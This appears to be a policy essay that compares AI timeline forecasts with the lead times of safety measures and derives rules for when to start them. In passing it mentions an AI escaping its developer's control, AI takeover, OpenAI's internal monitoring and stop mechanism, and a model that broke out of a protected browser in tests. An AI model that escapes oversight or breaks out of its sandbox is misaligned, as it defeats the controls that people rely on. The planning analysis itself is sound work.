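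The first three forecasters work together and share a model, yet their medians are 26 months apart and the late ends of their intervals differ by 40 years. The early ends are within five months of each other, so a planner worried about being late can get a fairly consistent answer from them.

Definitions can affect the forecast date more than the choice of forecaster does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and people checked, discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines. Rewording a question about the same event can also move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

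None of these events is the threshold at which a particular protection is needed. A model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon long before it matched top experts at everything, so a planner who uses a general AI forecast to estimate when that threshold will arrive will probably start too late.

### How far the dates move

The AI Futures Project publishes its revisions, so readers can see how far its dates move. In December 2025 it released a new model that put the dates about four years later. Isshiki's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (2026) gives the model's typical date for an automated coder as May 2031. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027.

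The Metaculus forecast moved the other way. Between August 2025 and July 2026, its date for weakly general AI became about 16 months later. The expected wait grew from about 20 months to about 25, even though 11 months had passed. The difference may partly reflect the question, which includes an Atari test that a company could ignore while building a very capable coding model.

A simple calculation in the August update shows why the dates are so unstable. Lifland and colleagues take the current speed-up that AI gives software engineers, *U*, and assume that *U* − 1 doubles every *D* months. They take 20 as Kokotajlo's estimate of the speed-up at which AI counts as an automated coder, so

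months to go = *D* × log₂(19 / (*U* − 1))

| Current speed-up (*U*) | Doubling time (*D*) | Months to go | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, Kokotajlo's median | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | 5 months | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.2, the top of the range in a study by METR | 5 months | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |

The two middle rows differ only in their estimates of how much AI helps engineers today, yet their dates are 20 months apart. Neither estimate is reliable. Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, while METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, thought its study's estimate was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

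In November 2026, new evidence about current progress moved the forecasts again. METR had spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

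Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent. All the authors now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In the forecast Ord reproduced, Kokotajlo had put the chance of that happening by January 2029 at 28 percent.

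This revision deserves attention, but it depends heavily on one report about one company. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors. Their simpler methods give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, but several use Anthropic's data or its employees' estimates of their own productivity, so they aren't fully independent. A faster rise in benchmark scores also doesn't guarantee that AI will soon do all the work of a research team.

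More data may not make the dates more certain soon. The AI Futures Project said that another year of evidence should, on average, narrow its forecast of when an automated coder will arrive, but that the uncertainty "could easily go up". If progress is slower than expected, the probability spreads over more distant years.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The AI Futures Project's August forecasts of the threshold dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, and its November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Both assumptions may be wrong. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed the start of training its next model from November to January to improve safety and security.

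A delay at one company may barely change the threshold date, because a rival may reach the threshold first. Amodei puts the leading American companies only a few months apart, and the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival and paused for a year while the rival carried on, the threshold would be reached three months later. A planner also shouldn't combine a forecast that assumes full-speed development with a plan that assumes a pause.

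### Measuring where AI is now

People can also disagree about whether a threshold has already been crossed. METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it analysed the results. It didn't consider these figures robust, and had said in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

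The highest reading is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months. At that rate, the gap between these two readings of the same model equals about 18 months of progress. If a government had set a threshold at 40 hours, a normal working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below it on the first reading and well above it on the other two.

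Time horizons also depend on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that they are around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen work inside AI companies. The same model could therefore have a horizon of 5 hours on that company work and 200 hours on easily checked software tasks, so a threshold in hours means little unless the kind of task is specified.

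### A threshold with four answers

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it can be to tell when a threshold was crossed, even with full access to a company's records. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. The doubling counts only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend looks likely to accelerate further.

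In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the acceleration was below a factor of two. METR, which had read the unredacted version of the report, calculated in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned toward thinking they had not. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from METR's work that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

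On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. The next day it told investors that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. A planner could still date the threshold anywhere from July to November, or later if they require an observed doubling.

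Outsiders can't narrow that range much. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish about the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and might show rivals how to go faster. Zinner reports that Anthropic has also admitted it noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. Benchmark scores come after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for those scores as proof will date the threshold crossing too late.

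Companies can also revise their thresholds, which can suddenly shift a threshold date even if AI capabilities have not changed. Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons between its previous report and its August *Risk Report* (2026).

### Thresholds that developers count as crossed

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's 2025 framework used that level for models that can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. In February 2026, OpenAI had treated an earlier model, as a precaution, as reaching the lower level, High.

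Anthropic counts its CB-1 threshold as crossed, but the crossing has no clear date. CB-1 concerns models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it said it had not established whether Claude Opus 4 needed them but could no longer rule this out. In June 2026 it judged that its models had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons.

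Dates like these are the latest possible threshold dates, because a model has an ability before its developer finishes testing for it. On 7 August, more than three weeks before the announcement about Astra, OpenAI had already said it couldn't rule out the Critical level.

For these thresholds, the latest start date has passed for any measure that isn't already working. Suppose a protection against AI at the Critical cyber level has a lead time of 30 months. For it to be ready by the date of OpenAI's announcement, work had to start by 1 March 2024. A government that starts on 1 January 2027 will have the protection on 1 July 2029, after an exposure period of 34 months. That exposure period is the same whether forecasts of 2027 or 2050 are right, and only a shorter lead time or an earlier start can reduce it.

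## Deciding when to start each measure

To choose a start date, planners have to weigh how long a measure takes to put in place against how soon AI might cross the threshold that calls for it. The table lists lead times for five measures, with a rating of the evidence for each.

| Preparation | Lead times observed or estimated | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights to SL5 | 2 to 3 years in most estimates, up to 5 years for some of the research | Weak: nobody has done it, and the estimates come from overlapping groups of people |
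| Passing a law and bringing it into force | 12 months (California's SB 53), 22 months (New York's RAISE Act), 63 months (the EU's rules for general-purpose models) | Exact dates, but few laws, and most bills fail |
| Building a regulator | 24 months from founding law to first penalty (US consumer bureau), at least 34 months to a first binding decision (EU AI Office) | Exact dates, but few agencies, with very different jobs |
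| Writing technical standards | 9 months (EU code of practice), 41 months (first AI Act standard with legal effect), 92 months (NIST's post-quantum cryptography) | The best of the five, though most of the AI Act standards are unfinished |
| Bringing alignment research into use | 4 to 55 months from laboratory result to first major use | Poor: three methods, none of which has clearly become reliable |

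The rows aren't directly comparable, because the times end at different events and some steps can't start until others are finished. For example, if a state took nine months to get a bill signed, as with SB 53, and then two years to issue a first penalty, as the consumer bureau did, it would need 33 months to get from a bill to a fine.

A company that overestimates its current weight security will need longer than planned to reach a higher level, and companies' current levels are in doubt. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues questioned whether Anthropic and OpenAI had reached SL3, since neither was yet secure against current AI agents. They added that the companies might rate better on the security of model weights alone.

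Most of these lead times fall between one and five years. Forecasts of the threshold date vary much more, with Kokotajlo's and Ord's 80 percent intervals both covering decades. Hardly any measures begun now will be ready if the threshold comes in 2027, but almost all will be if it comes in 2050, even after a delay of several years. The start date therefore matters most if the threshold falls between those dates, and Kokotajlo puts nearly half of his probability between January 2029 and January 2037.

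### The chance of being late

A measure is late if AI crosses the threshold before the readiness date. If *F*(*d*) is the probability that AI crosses the threshold by date *d*, then

chance of being late = *F*(readiness date)

Ord's essay for Forethought gives Kokotajlo's forecast for each presidential term. Adding up the probabilities gives *F* at the end of each term: 28 percent by January 2029, 63 percent by January 2033 and 76 percent by January 2037.

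| Lead time | Late if begun at the end of 2026 | Late if begun at the end of 2030 | Late if begun at the end of 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 28% | 63% | 76% |
| 6 years | 63% | 76% | over 76% |
| 10 years | 76% | over 76% | over 76% |

A two-year measure that waits four years has the same chance of being late as a six-year measure that begins today. A company that starts a 30-month SL5 plan at the end of 2026 and allows 50 months for it, as the British building record suggests, would finish in early 2031. Kokotajlo's median for the threshold is 2030, so a company that keeps to this cautious schedule still has at best about an even chance of being ready in time.

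These figures depend on whose forecast the planner uses. Ord's 80 percent interval for transformative AI starts three years after his essay, so he gives it about a 10 percent chance of arriving by March 2029. A planner who shares his view would see about a 10 percent chance that a two-year measure begun now will be late.

Kokotajlo's own forecast has moved the other way. Ord's essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 18 March 2026, and in April the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI matching top experts had moved about 18 months earlier. If his whole distribution moved by that much, the chance that a two-year measure would be late rises from 28 percent to 40 percent or more. In November the project's forecasters gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of such AI before 2028, so a two-year measure begun now would have at least that chance of being late. The calculations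 below keep the March figures because they cover the most dates, but on Kokotajlo's newer view they probably understate the chance of being late.

### When the whole loss falls at the crossing

Starting early has drawbacks, so a planner deciding when to begin a measure needs to know what would happen if it were late, as well as how likely that is.

If all the harm happens on the day AI crosses the threshold, a measure has to be working on that day and is useless afterwards. This might be the case for an AI that escapes its developer's control as soon as it can. For example, a government could start a measure that takes two years to put in place at either the end of 2026 or the end of 2030.

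Waiting does harm only if the threshold comes between January 2029, when the measure would be ready with the earlier start, and January 2033, when it would be ready with the later one. An earlier threshold would come too soon for either start date, and a later one would leave enough time for both. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the chance that the threshold falls between the two dates is 35 percent (63 − 28).

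Let *L* be the loss that the measure would prevent, *c* the yearly cost of having started earlier, *n* the number of years of delay, and *p* the chance that the threshold falls between the two readiness dates. Starting now pays if

*p* × *L* > *n* × *c*

An early start is worth its cost if 0.35 × *L* exceeds 4 × *c*, which means the loss *L* has to be more than about 11.4 times the yearly cost *c*. If starting early costs $50 million a year, the measure would have to prevent a loss of more than about $570 million.

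The yearly cost *c* of starting early includes upkeep, staff time that could go to other work, and interest on money spent sooner. It should also include the value of what the planner would have learned by waiting, such as a cheaper design. It mostly excludes the price of construction, because the government pays that on either start date.

*L* should also be reduced, because few measures are certain to be finished and few would prevent the whole loss. If a measure has a 50% chance of being finished and would then prevent half of the damage, *L* is only a quarter of the total damage, so the total damage has to exceed about 46 times the yearly cost instead of 11.4 times.

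The rule makes disagreements about timelines matter somewhat less, because it depends on how much probability a forecaster puts on each year around the readiness date, not on the forecaster's median. Kokotajlo's 35 percentage points over four years come to 8.75 a year. Ord gives about 10 percent by March 2029 and about 20 percent by March 2031, or 5 points a year. On Ord's figures, avoiding a two-year delay is worthwhile if the loss is more than 20 times the yearly cost. Their medians are eight years apart, but the losses that would justify starting now differ by less than a factor of two. If a measure would prevent a loss 100 times its yearly cost, both forecasts support starting at once.

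### When harm continues until the measure works

Many dangers do harm over a long period. For example, once AI can find and exploit flaws in well-defended computer systems, attackers can keep using it until defenders have a countermeasure. Suppose each year of exposure does harm *h*.

Delaying the measure by a month adds a month of exposure if AI crosses the threshold before the measure is ready, and otherwise adds nothing. For a small delay,

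expected cost of the delay = *F*(readiness date) × *h* × length of the delay

A two-year measure started at the end of 2026 has a 28 percent chance of being late, so a one-month delay adds 0.28 months of expected exposure. Under the continuing-harm rule, avoiding the delay is worthwhile if *h* is more than about 3.6 times the yearly cost *c*.

A four-year delay adds exposure in two cases. There is a 28 percent chance that the threshold comes before January 2029, and the delay then adds four full years. There is a 35 percent chance that it comes in the four years after that, and the delay then adds two years on average if the probability is spread evenly. The expected extra exposure is 0.28 × 4 + 0.35 × 2, or about 1.8 years. Starting now is better if 1.8 × *h* exceeds 4 × *c*, which means a yearly harm of more than 2.2 times the yearly cost. The required ratio is lower than for a one-month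 delay because the chance of already being exposed keeps growing while the government waits.

The table applies both rules to a four-year delay. Kokotajlo leaves 24 percent for everything after January 2037, including more than 10 percentage points for after 2050. That leaves at most 14 points for the 14 years in between, so the last row assumes one point a year.

| Lead time | Chance that the threshold falls between the readiness dates | Single loss: start now if *L* exceeds | Extra expected exposure | Continuing harm: start now if *h* exceeds |
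|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 35% | 11 × *c* | 1.8 years | 2.2 × *c* |
| 6 years | 13% | 31 × *c* | 2.8 years | 1.4 × *c* |
| 10 years | about 4% | about 100 × *c* | 3.1 years | 1.3 × *c* |

Under the single-loss rule, the two-year measure is the most urgent and the ten-year measure can most easily wait, but the continuing-harm rule reverses this order. A ten-year measure will probably be late whenever it begins, so delaying it another four years barely changes its chance of being ready for the crossing. But if harm accumulates while the measure is late, almost every month of delay adds a month of harm, because the measure is so likely to be late.

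Once AI has crossed a threshold, *F* is 100 percent for any measure that isn't working yet. If the danger continues after the crossing, every month of delay adds a full month of exposure, whereas if the danger lay entirely in the moment of crossing, it would be pointless to prepare for it now. AI at the Critical cyber level, which OpenAI says it reached with GPT-6 Astra, is surely closer to a continuing danger, so a planner shouldn't give up on a protection just because its latest start date has passed.

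Theft of model weights falls between the two. It resembles a single loss because nobody can undo it, but it can happen at any time while the weights are exposed. If the chance of a theft is 5 percent a year, the expected yearly harm is 0.05 × *L*, where *L* is the loss from a theft. Starting the two-year measure now is then worthwhile if *L* is more than about 44 times the yearly cost. This calculation works only while the total chance of theft stays small. After ten years of exposure, someone may well have taken the weights already, so a further year of protection is worth less.

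The continuing-harm rule also depends on late measures still working. In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that plans due to produce results after AI has transformed the world are likely to be badly disrupted. A regulator designed for companies run by people might be of little use by then. To the extent that he is right, slow measures lose the priority the rule gives them, and planners should look for versions that can be ready sooner.

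### Why the average lead time misleads

The measures discussed so far have had known lead times, but research rarely does. Suppose a method is equally likely to take two years or ten, and work on it begins at the end of 2026. It has a 28 percent chance of being late if it takes two years and a 76 percent chance if it takes ten, so its overall chance of being late is 52 percent. Using the average lead time of six years would give 63 percent, which is too high.

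Using the average overstates the danger here because Kokotajlo's probability rises steeply at first and then levels off. Finishing four years early lowers the risk by 35 percentage points, while finishing four years late raises it by only 13.

With a different forecast, using the average can instead make the risk of being late look too low. If AI were certain to cross the threshold in January 2034, a planner who used the six-year average would expect to be ready a year early and would see no risk, even though the real chance of being late would be 50 percent.

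A planner who uses the average lead time would overestimate the chance that this method will be late, but underestimate the expected exposure. Compared with a two-year lead time, a six-year lead time adds about 1.8 years of expected exposure, and a ten-year lead time adds about 4.6 (1.8 + 2.8). An even chance of two or ten years therefore adds 2.3 years, almost six months more than a six-year lead time does.

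For continuing harm, uncertainty about the lead time never reduces expected exposure and usually increases it, whatever the forecast for when AI will cross the threshold. Each extra month of delay adds at least as much expected harm as the month before, because the chance that AI has crossed the threshold can only grow. This is a reason to spend money on making a lead time more predictable, for example with a pilot site for SL5, even if the average stays the same.

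All these calculations also assume that the lead time and the threshold date are independent, but they may not be. If AI progress is fast, AI may also write the secure software sooner. Short lead times would then tend to coincide with early thresholds, which would lower the chance of being late. Fast AI progress would not, however, shorten the wait for an electrical transformer for a new data centre.

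### Should everyone plan for short timelines?

In their review of AGI forecasting for RAND, Sarma and colleagues recommend that security and safety policies "should assume the shorter of plausible timelines". They reason that building AI evaluation capacity too early wastes some money, while meeting a dangerous capability unprepared could be far worse.

They apply this advice only to security and safety, and they want support for research and talent to continue regardless of the forecasts. Their word "shorter" does not have to mean the shortest date anyone defends.

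They also argue against favouring early dates too strongly. Money spent on a speculative danger isn't available for a present one. Hasty rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and can discourage research without anyone knowing what was lost. And if the possible catastrophe is large enough, the argument that starting late is worse than starting early can justify almost any precaution. The start rules share that weakness, because a large enough *L* always implies that every measure should begin today. They help only if the planner estimates the loss honestly and remembers that the same money could pay for another measure.

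How a planner uses an early date matters as much as the date itself. A government that assumes AI will cross the threshold in January 2028 might treat that date as a reason to start every measure now. If it instead uses the date to decide which measures are worth doing, it will drop every measure that takes longer than a year, including most of those in the first table. Yet on Kokotajlo's March forecast, a two-year measure begun now has a 72 percent chance of being ready in time. Sarma and colleagues concede that many preparations would not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines, and conclude that governments should begin immediately and give priority to whatever they can finish quickly.

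An earlier forecast strengthens the case for starting now when harm continues, but can weaken it when the loss falls all at once. Suppose a forecast puts 65 percent probability before January 2029 and another 12 percent in the four years after that. For the two-year measure, the threshold for a one-time loss to justify starting now rises from 11 to 33 times the yearly cost, because most of the probability falls before the measure could be ready. With continuing harm, the threshold falls from 2.2 to 1.4 times the yearly cost. Very short timelines are therefore a strong reason to look for faster measures, but only sometimes a stronger reason to hurry the slow ones.

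### The case for work that pays off later

Ord thinks people who already work on AI risk may have focused too much on the possibility that transformative AI arrives early, while governments have prepared too little for it. In his essay for Forethought, he gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have a real effect because the writer has to plan it, win a contract and write it, then wait for the publisher and for readers. Ord used to believe there wasn't enough time left for another one. But he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about one in five, so the book keeps about 80 percent of the value it would have if there were no deadline.

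Kokotajlo's forecast implies a much larger discount. His median is 2030, so a book begun in March 2026 would have no better than an even chance of taking effect in time. To be the better choice, it would have to be at least twice as valuable as a project that takes effect immediately. That is demanding but not impossible. Ord observes that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best, and he guesses that if the best option takes five to ten years, it would still be the best about half the time.

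Ord's examples include founding a research field, training students and rising through a government department. He recalls that ten years ago Allan Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete to hire them. The specialists a regulator needs come from this same slow growth, so a government can't find them at short notice.

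Whether to do a project and when to start it are separate decisions, though they are often confused in the argument about timelines. A high chance of being late counts against doing the project at all, but it is no reason to wait. Suppose a six-year measure costs $1 billion in total and would prevent a single loss of $10 billion. With a 37 percent chance of being ready in time, its expected benefit is $3.7 billion, so it is worth doing. If the government waits four years to start, the chance falls to 24 percent and the expected benefit to $2.4 billion.

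The start rules have so far treated an hour of work or a dollar as equally useful whenever the threshold comes. William MacAskill and Mia Taylor question that in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which they describe as a rough research note. They compare worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For work meant to stop AI from taking over, they calculate

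impact = reduction in the chance of takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover

They estimate that the second factor is 30 to 50 percent higher in the 2035 world than in the 2027 one, mainly because a faster transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

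MacAskill and Taylor think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can contribute immediately should probably concentrate on short timelines. They think funders probably should not, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well without time to train people and launch projects. Overall, they think work to prevent a takeover has the most leverage if timelines are 2 to 10 years, while work to improve the future in other ways, such as protecting democratic institutions, has the most leverage if timelines are longer than 10 years.

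The percentages deserve little weight because they rest on judgements about how authoritarian governments would affect the future and how quickly society learns. The division between people and money is more useful. According to Forethought's note, people often need to start now on strategies that would help only if AI comes late. One example is building a community of AI safety researchers in China, since that would take years and China is more likely to lead the field by then.

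Ord also proposes dividing the work, with different people specialising in different arrival dates for transformative AI. In an interview recorded in July 2026 and published by Wiblin (2026), he kept his median of 2038 but said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. He accepted that work for short timelines has the advantages of being more concrete and more neglected, but rejected the advice that everyone should choose projects that produce results within a year or two. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, adds that people can divide the work this way even if they agree on the probabilities. In Delaney's view, staff at leading AI companies and officials in key posts should focus more on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones.

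A government can divide its own effort in the same way. Its existing security specialists can protect current models while a different budget pays for standards and training. This works only if the measures don't compete for the same few people. The cases of the consumer bureau and the EU AI Office suggest that skilled staff are scarcer than money, and a specialist who spends 2027 drafting a standard for 2030 isn't available to inspect laboratories that year.

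### An earlier attempt: would a treaty come in time?

*Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* (Guest, 2023) compares a lead time with a deadline for a different measure, an agreement between the United States and China to regulate the training of powerful AI. Guest counts from what he calls a *risk awareness moment*, when concern about extreme risks from AI is so high that drastic steps become possible. He expected a signed agreement about four years after that moment, with a 90 percent interval of two to eight years.

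He started from the time that past agreements had taken to negotiate.

| Past agreements | Weight | Average negotiating time |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia | 10% | 3.4 years |
| First agreements to cover each main category of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 years |
| Richer countries' inspection agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency | 20% | 9.4 years |
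| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 years |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 years |

The weighted average is 4.5 years. Guest shortened it slightly, mainly because he expected frightened leaders to negotiate faster. Without the inspection agreements, the average would be 3.3 years. The classes contain only agreements that countries signed, so talks that dragged on and collapsed don't lengthen the average.

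Guest dealt with the chance of failure separately. He put the chance that the United States and China would negotiate seriously at about 40 percent, assuming that the public and policymakers in both countries were already alarmed and that campaigners pushed hard. He multiplied a 60 percent chance that the United States and its allies would want the agreement by a 70 percent chance that they and China would then negotiate seriously. He also gave a 70 percent chance that countries would be applying the agreement or mostly following it within six months of signing.

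Guest left open whether four years would be soon enough, because he hadn't estimated when a catastrophe might make the agreement useless. A reply to his report used his four-year figure and forecasts of transformative AI with a median of 2045, and put the chance of having enough time at 40 percent or more. Guest's own figure of 40 percent is the chance that countries try to reach an agreement. Someone who accepted both figures, and treated them as independent, would put the chance of an agreement in time at about 16 percent.

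The newer forecasts allow a fresh calculation. If the risk awareness moment came at the end of 2026, which is a generous assumption, Kokotajlo's March forecast gives roughly an even chance that AI would already match top experts four years later. Multiplying the chance that it would not by Guest's 40 percent gives about a 20 percent chance of a signed agreement before then. Using Ord's one in five chance of transformative AI by early 2031 instead gives about 32 percent. On Kokotajlo's figures, an agreement would be late 28 percent of the time if the talks took two years, the short end of Guest's interval, and about 70 percent of the time if they took eight.

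Planners cannot choose the start date in this case, because negotiations have to wait until leaders are alarmed. Guest was therefore most interested in work that could begin before then, especially on ways to monitor the computing power that each side uses for AI. Ord told Wiblin that people dismiss such checks too quickly, often after less than a day's thought. During the Cold War, he said, the two sides eventually thought of sawing surplus bombers in half on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see the pieces.

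## Acting on a warning sign

Treaty talks have to wait until leaders are alarmed, but planners can choose whether to wait before starting most other measures. A planner can name a *trigger*, an observable event agreed on as the signal to start, instead of forecasting when a threshold will be reached, and can spend little until the trigger happens. The *warning time* is the time between the trigger and the threshold.

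This saves money if the danger never comes, but it works only if

warning time > time to test + time to decide + time to activate

If nobody has prepared the measure, the last term is its whole lead time.

OpenAI monitors its own research for worrying activity, and said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting any. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. By November OpenAI had built a "Control Room" that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. On these figures, a stop can take about an hour, nearly all of it spent raising the alert and deciding whether to act. For a secure building, most of the time goes into construction,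 since a company can decide in a week but then needs years to build.

### Triggers in the developers' frameworks

Leading AI developers already base their safety frameworks on triggers. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one at the Critical level could open new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also requires safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release the model. A group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

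Other developers use different triggers for the same danger. Anterola and colleagues compared developers' cyber thresholds in July 2026. OpenAI's depend on what a model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's depends on how much expected harm the model would add, so someone has to estimate that harm to know whether the model has reached the threshold. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no cyber threshold. Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic had an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level, so a government that used that level as its own trigger would be relying on one company's tests.

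A threshold should also have a safety margin, since dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and add that developers should specify in advance which protections each threshold requires. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18. Companies tended to promise to develop protections instead of naming them, and many wrote only that they "may consider" steps such as a pause.

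Stelling and colleagues judged companies' documents rather than their conduct, and used a demanding standard, so a low score doesn't prove that a company would react badly. The unnamed protections still make planning difficult, because nobody can estimate how long a protection will take to activate if the company hasn't chosen it yet. Without that estimate, nobody can say whether the warning is long enough.

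### How much warning a trigger gives

If an ability doubles at a steady pace, the warning time follows from the number of doublings between the trigger and the threshold:

warning time = log₂(threshold ÷ trigger) × doubling time

Suppose AI becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours, and a government sets its trigger at 10 hours. The time horizon has to double twice to get from 10 hours to 40. Anthropic estimates that each doubling takes about four months, which would give the government about eight months of warning. METR's January 2026 table put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which would leave just under six months.

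The table turns the formula round and shows how far below the threshold a trigger must lie to give a certain warning.

| Warning needed | Threshold ÷ trigger, doubling every 4 months | Threshold ÷ trigger, doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| 12 months | 8 | 17 |
| 24 months | 64 | about 290 |
| 30 months | about 180 | about 1,200 |

For a measure that takes 24 months and a threshold of 40 hours, the trigger would be a horizon of 38 minutes at the slower pace and 8 minutes at the faster one. At the faster pace, a government would have to start an expensive programme when a model could do something that takes a skilled person eight minutes, which few ministers would find alarming. The two doubling times differ by about a month, but the triggers differ by a factor of more than four because a small error in the pace compounds over many doublings.

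The formula assumes steady growth. If each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before, starting from four months, six doublings would take under 19 months instead of 24. This is a real concern because METR has found that Anthropic's progress has sped up since October 2025. Growth might also slow down, in which case the planner would have more warning than expected and would only have started early.

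A warning sign can go undetected until the next test, which shortens the time left to respond. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, measured progress in *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase and to leave a sixfold buffer between the point where its tests would give a warning and the point where the danger began. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the buffer would last about nine months. But if a model fell just short of triggering a warning at one test, effective compute could grow fourfold before the next, which would take about seven months and leave about two to decide and act.

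Measurement error could cause a trigger defined in hours of time horizon to fire more than a year early or late. METR's lowest and highest estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon were more than four doublings apart.

### Seven months from High to Critical

OpenAI's cybersecurity levels give a rough check on how much time a warning sign allows. The company first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra as the first Critical model on 1 September, 208 days later. A government that had used the first announcement as its trigger would have had a little under seven months to put all its measures in place.

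Anthropic's constitutional classifiers took four months from paper to deployment, so they would have fitted into that time. California's SB 53 took 12 months from introduction to its first duties, which would have been too long. A measure with an activation time of six months would have fitted only if the government had decided in less than four weeks.

This is only one interval, and its start and end dates are both uncertain. OpenAI applied the High label as a precaution, so its models may have reached that level later, which would make the true interval shorter. Astra's abilities also predate the announcement, which shortens it too. But the interval could be longer if an earlier model reached High without anyone noticing. The levels aren't points on a numerical scale, so nobody can derive a doubling time from them. Still, seven months is close to what the formula gives for a trigger at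 a third or a quarter of the threshold, and it is far too short for most of the measures that governments would have to prepare.

OpenAI first warned about Astra on 7 August. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the evidence came from evaluations over the previous few days and that the company had reached its conclusion the night before.

Confirming that Astra had reached the Critical level took another 25 days. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. In sessions led by experts, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer running it. If OpenAI had waited for this evidence, it would have tightened its security almost four weeks later.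 Acting as soon as a company can't rule out a danger shortens the testing stage but causes some false alarms.

### What companies did within weeks

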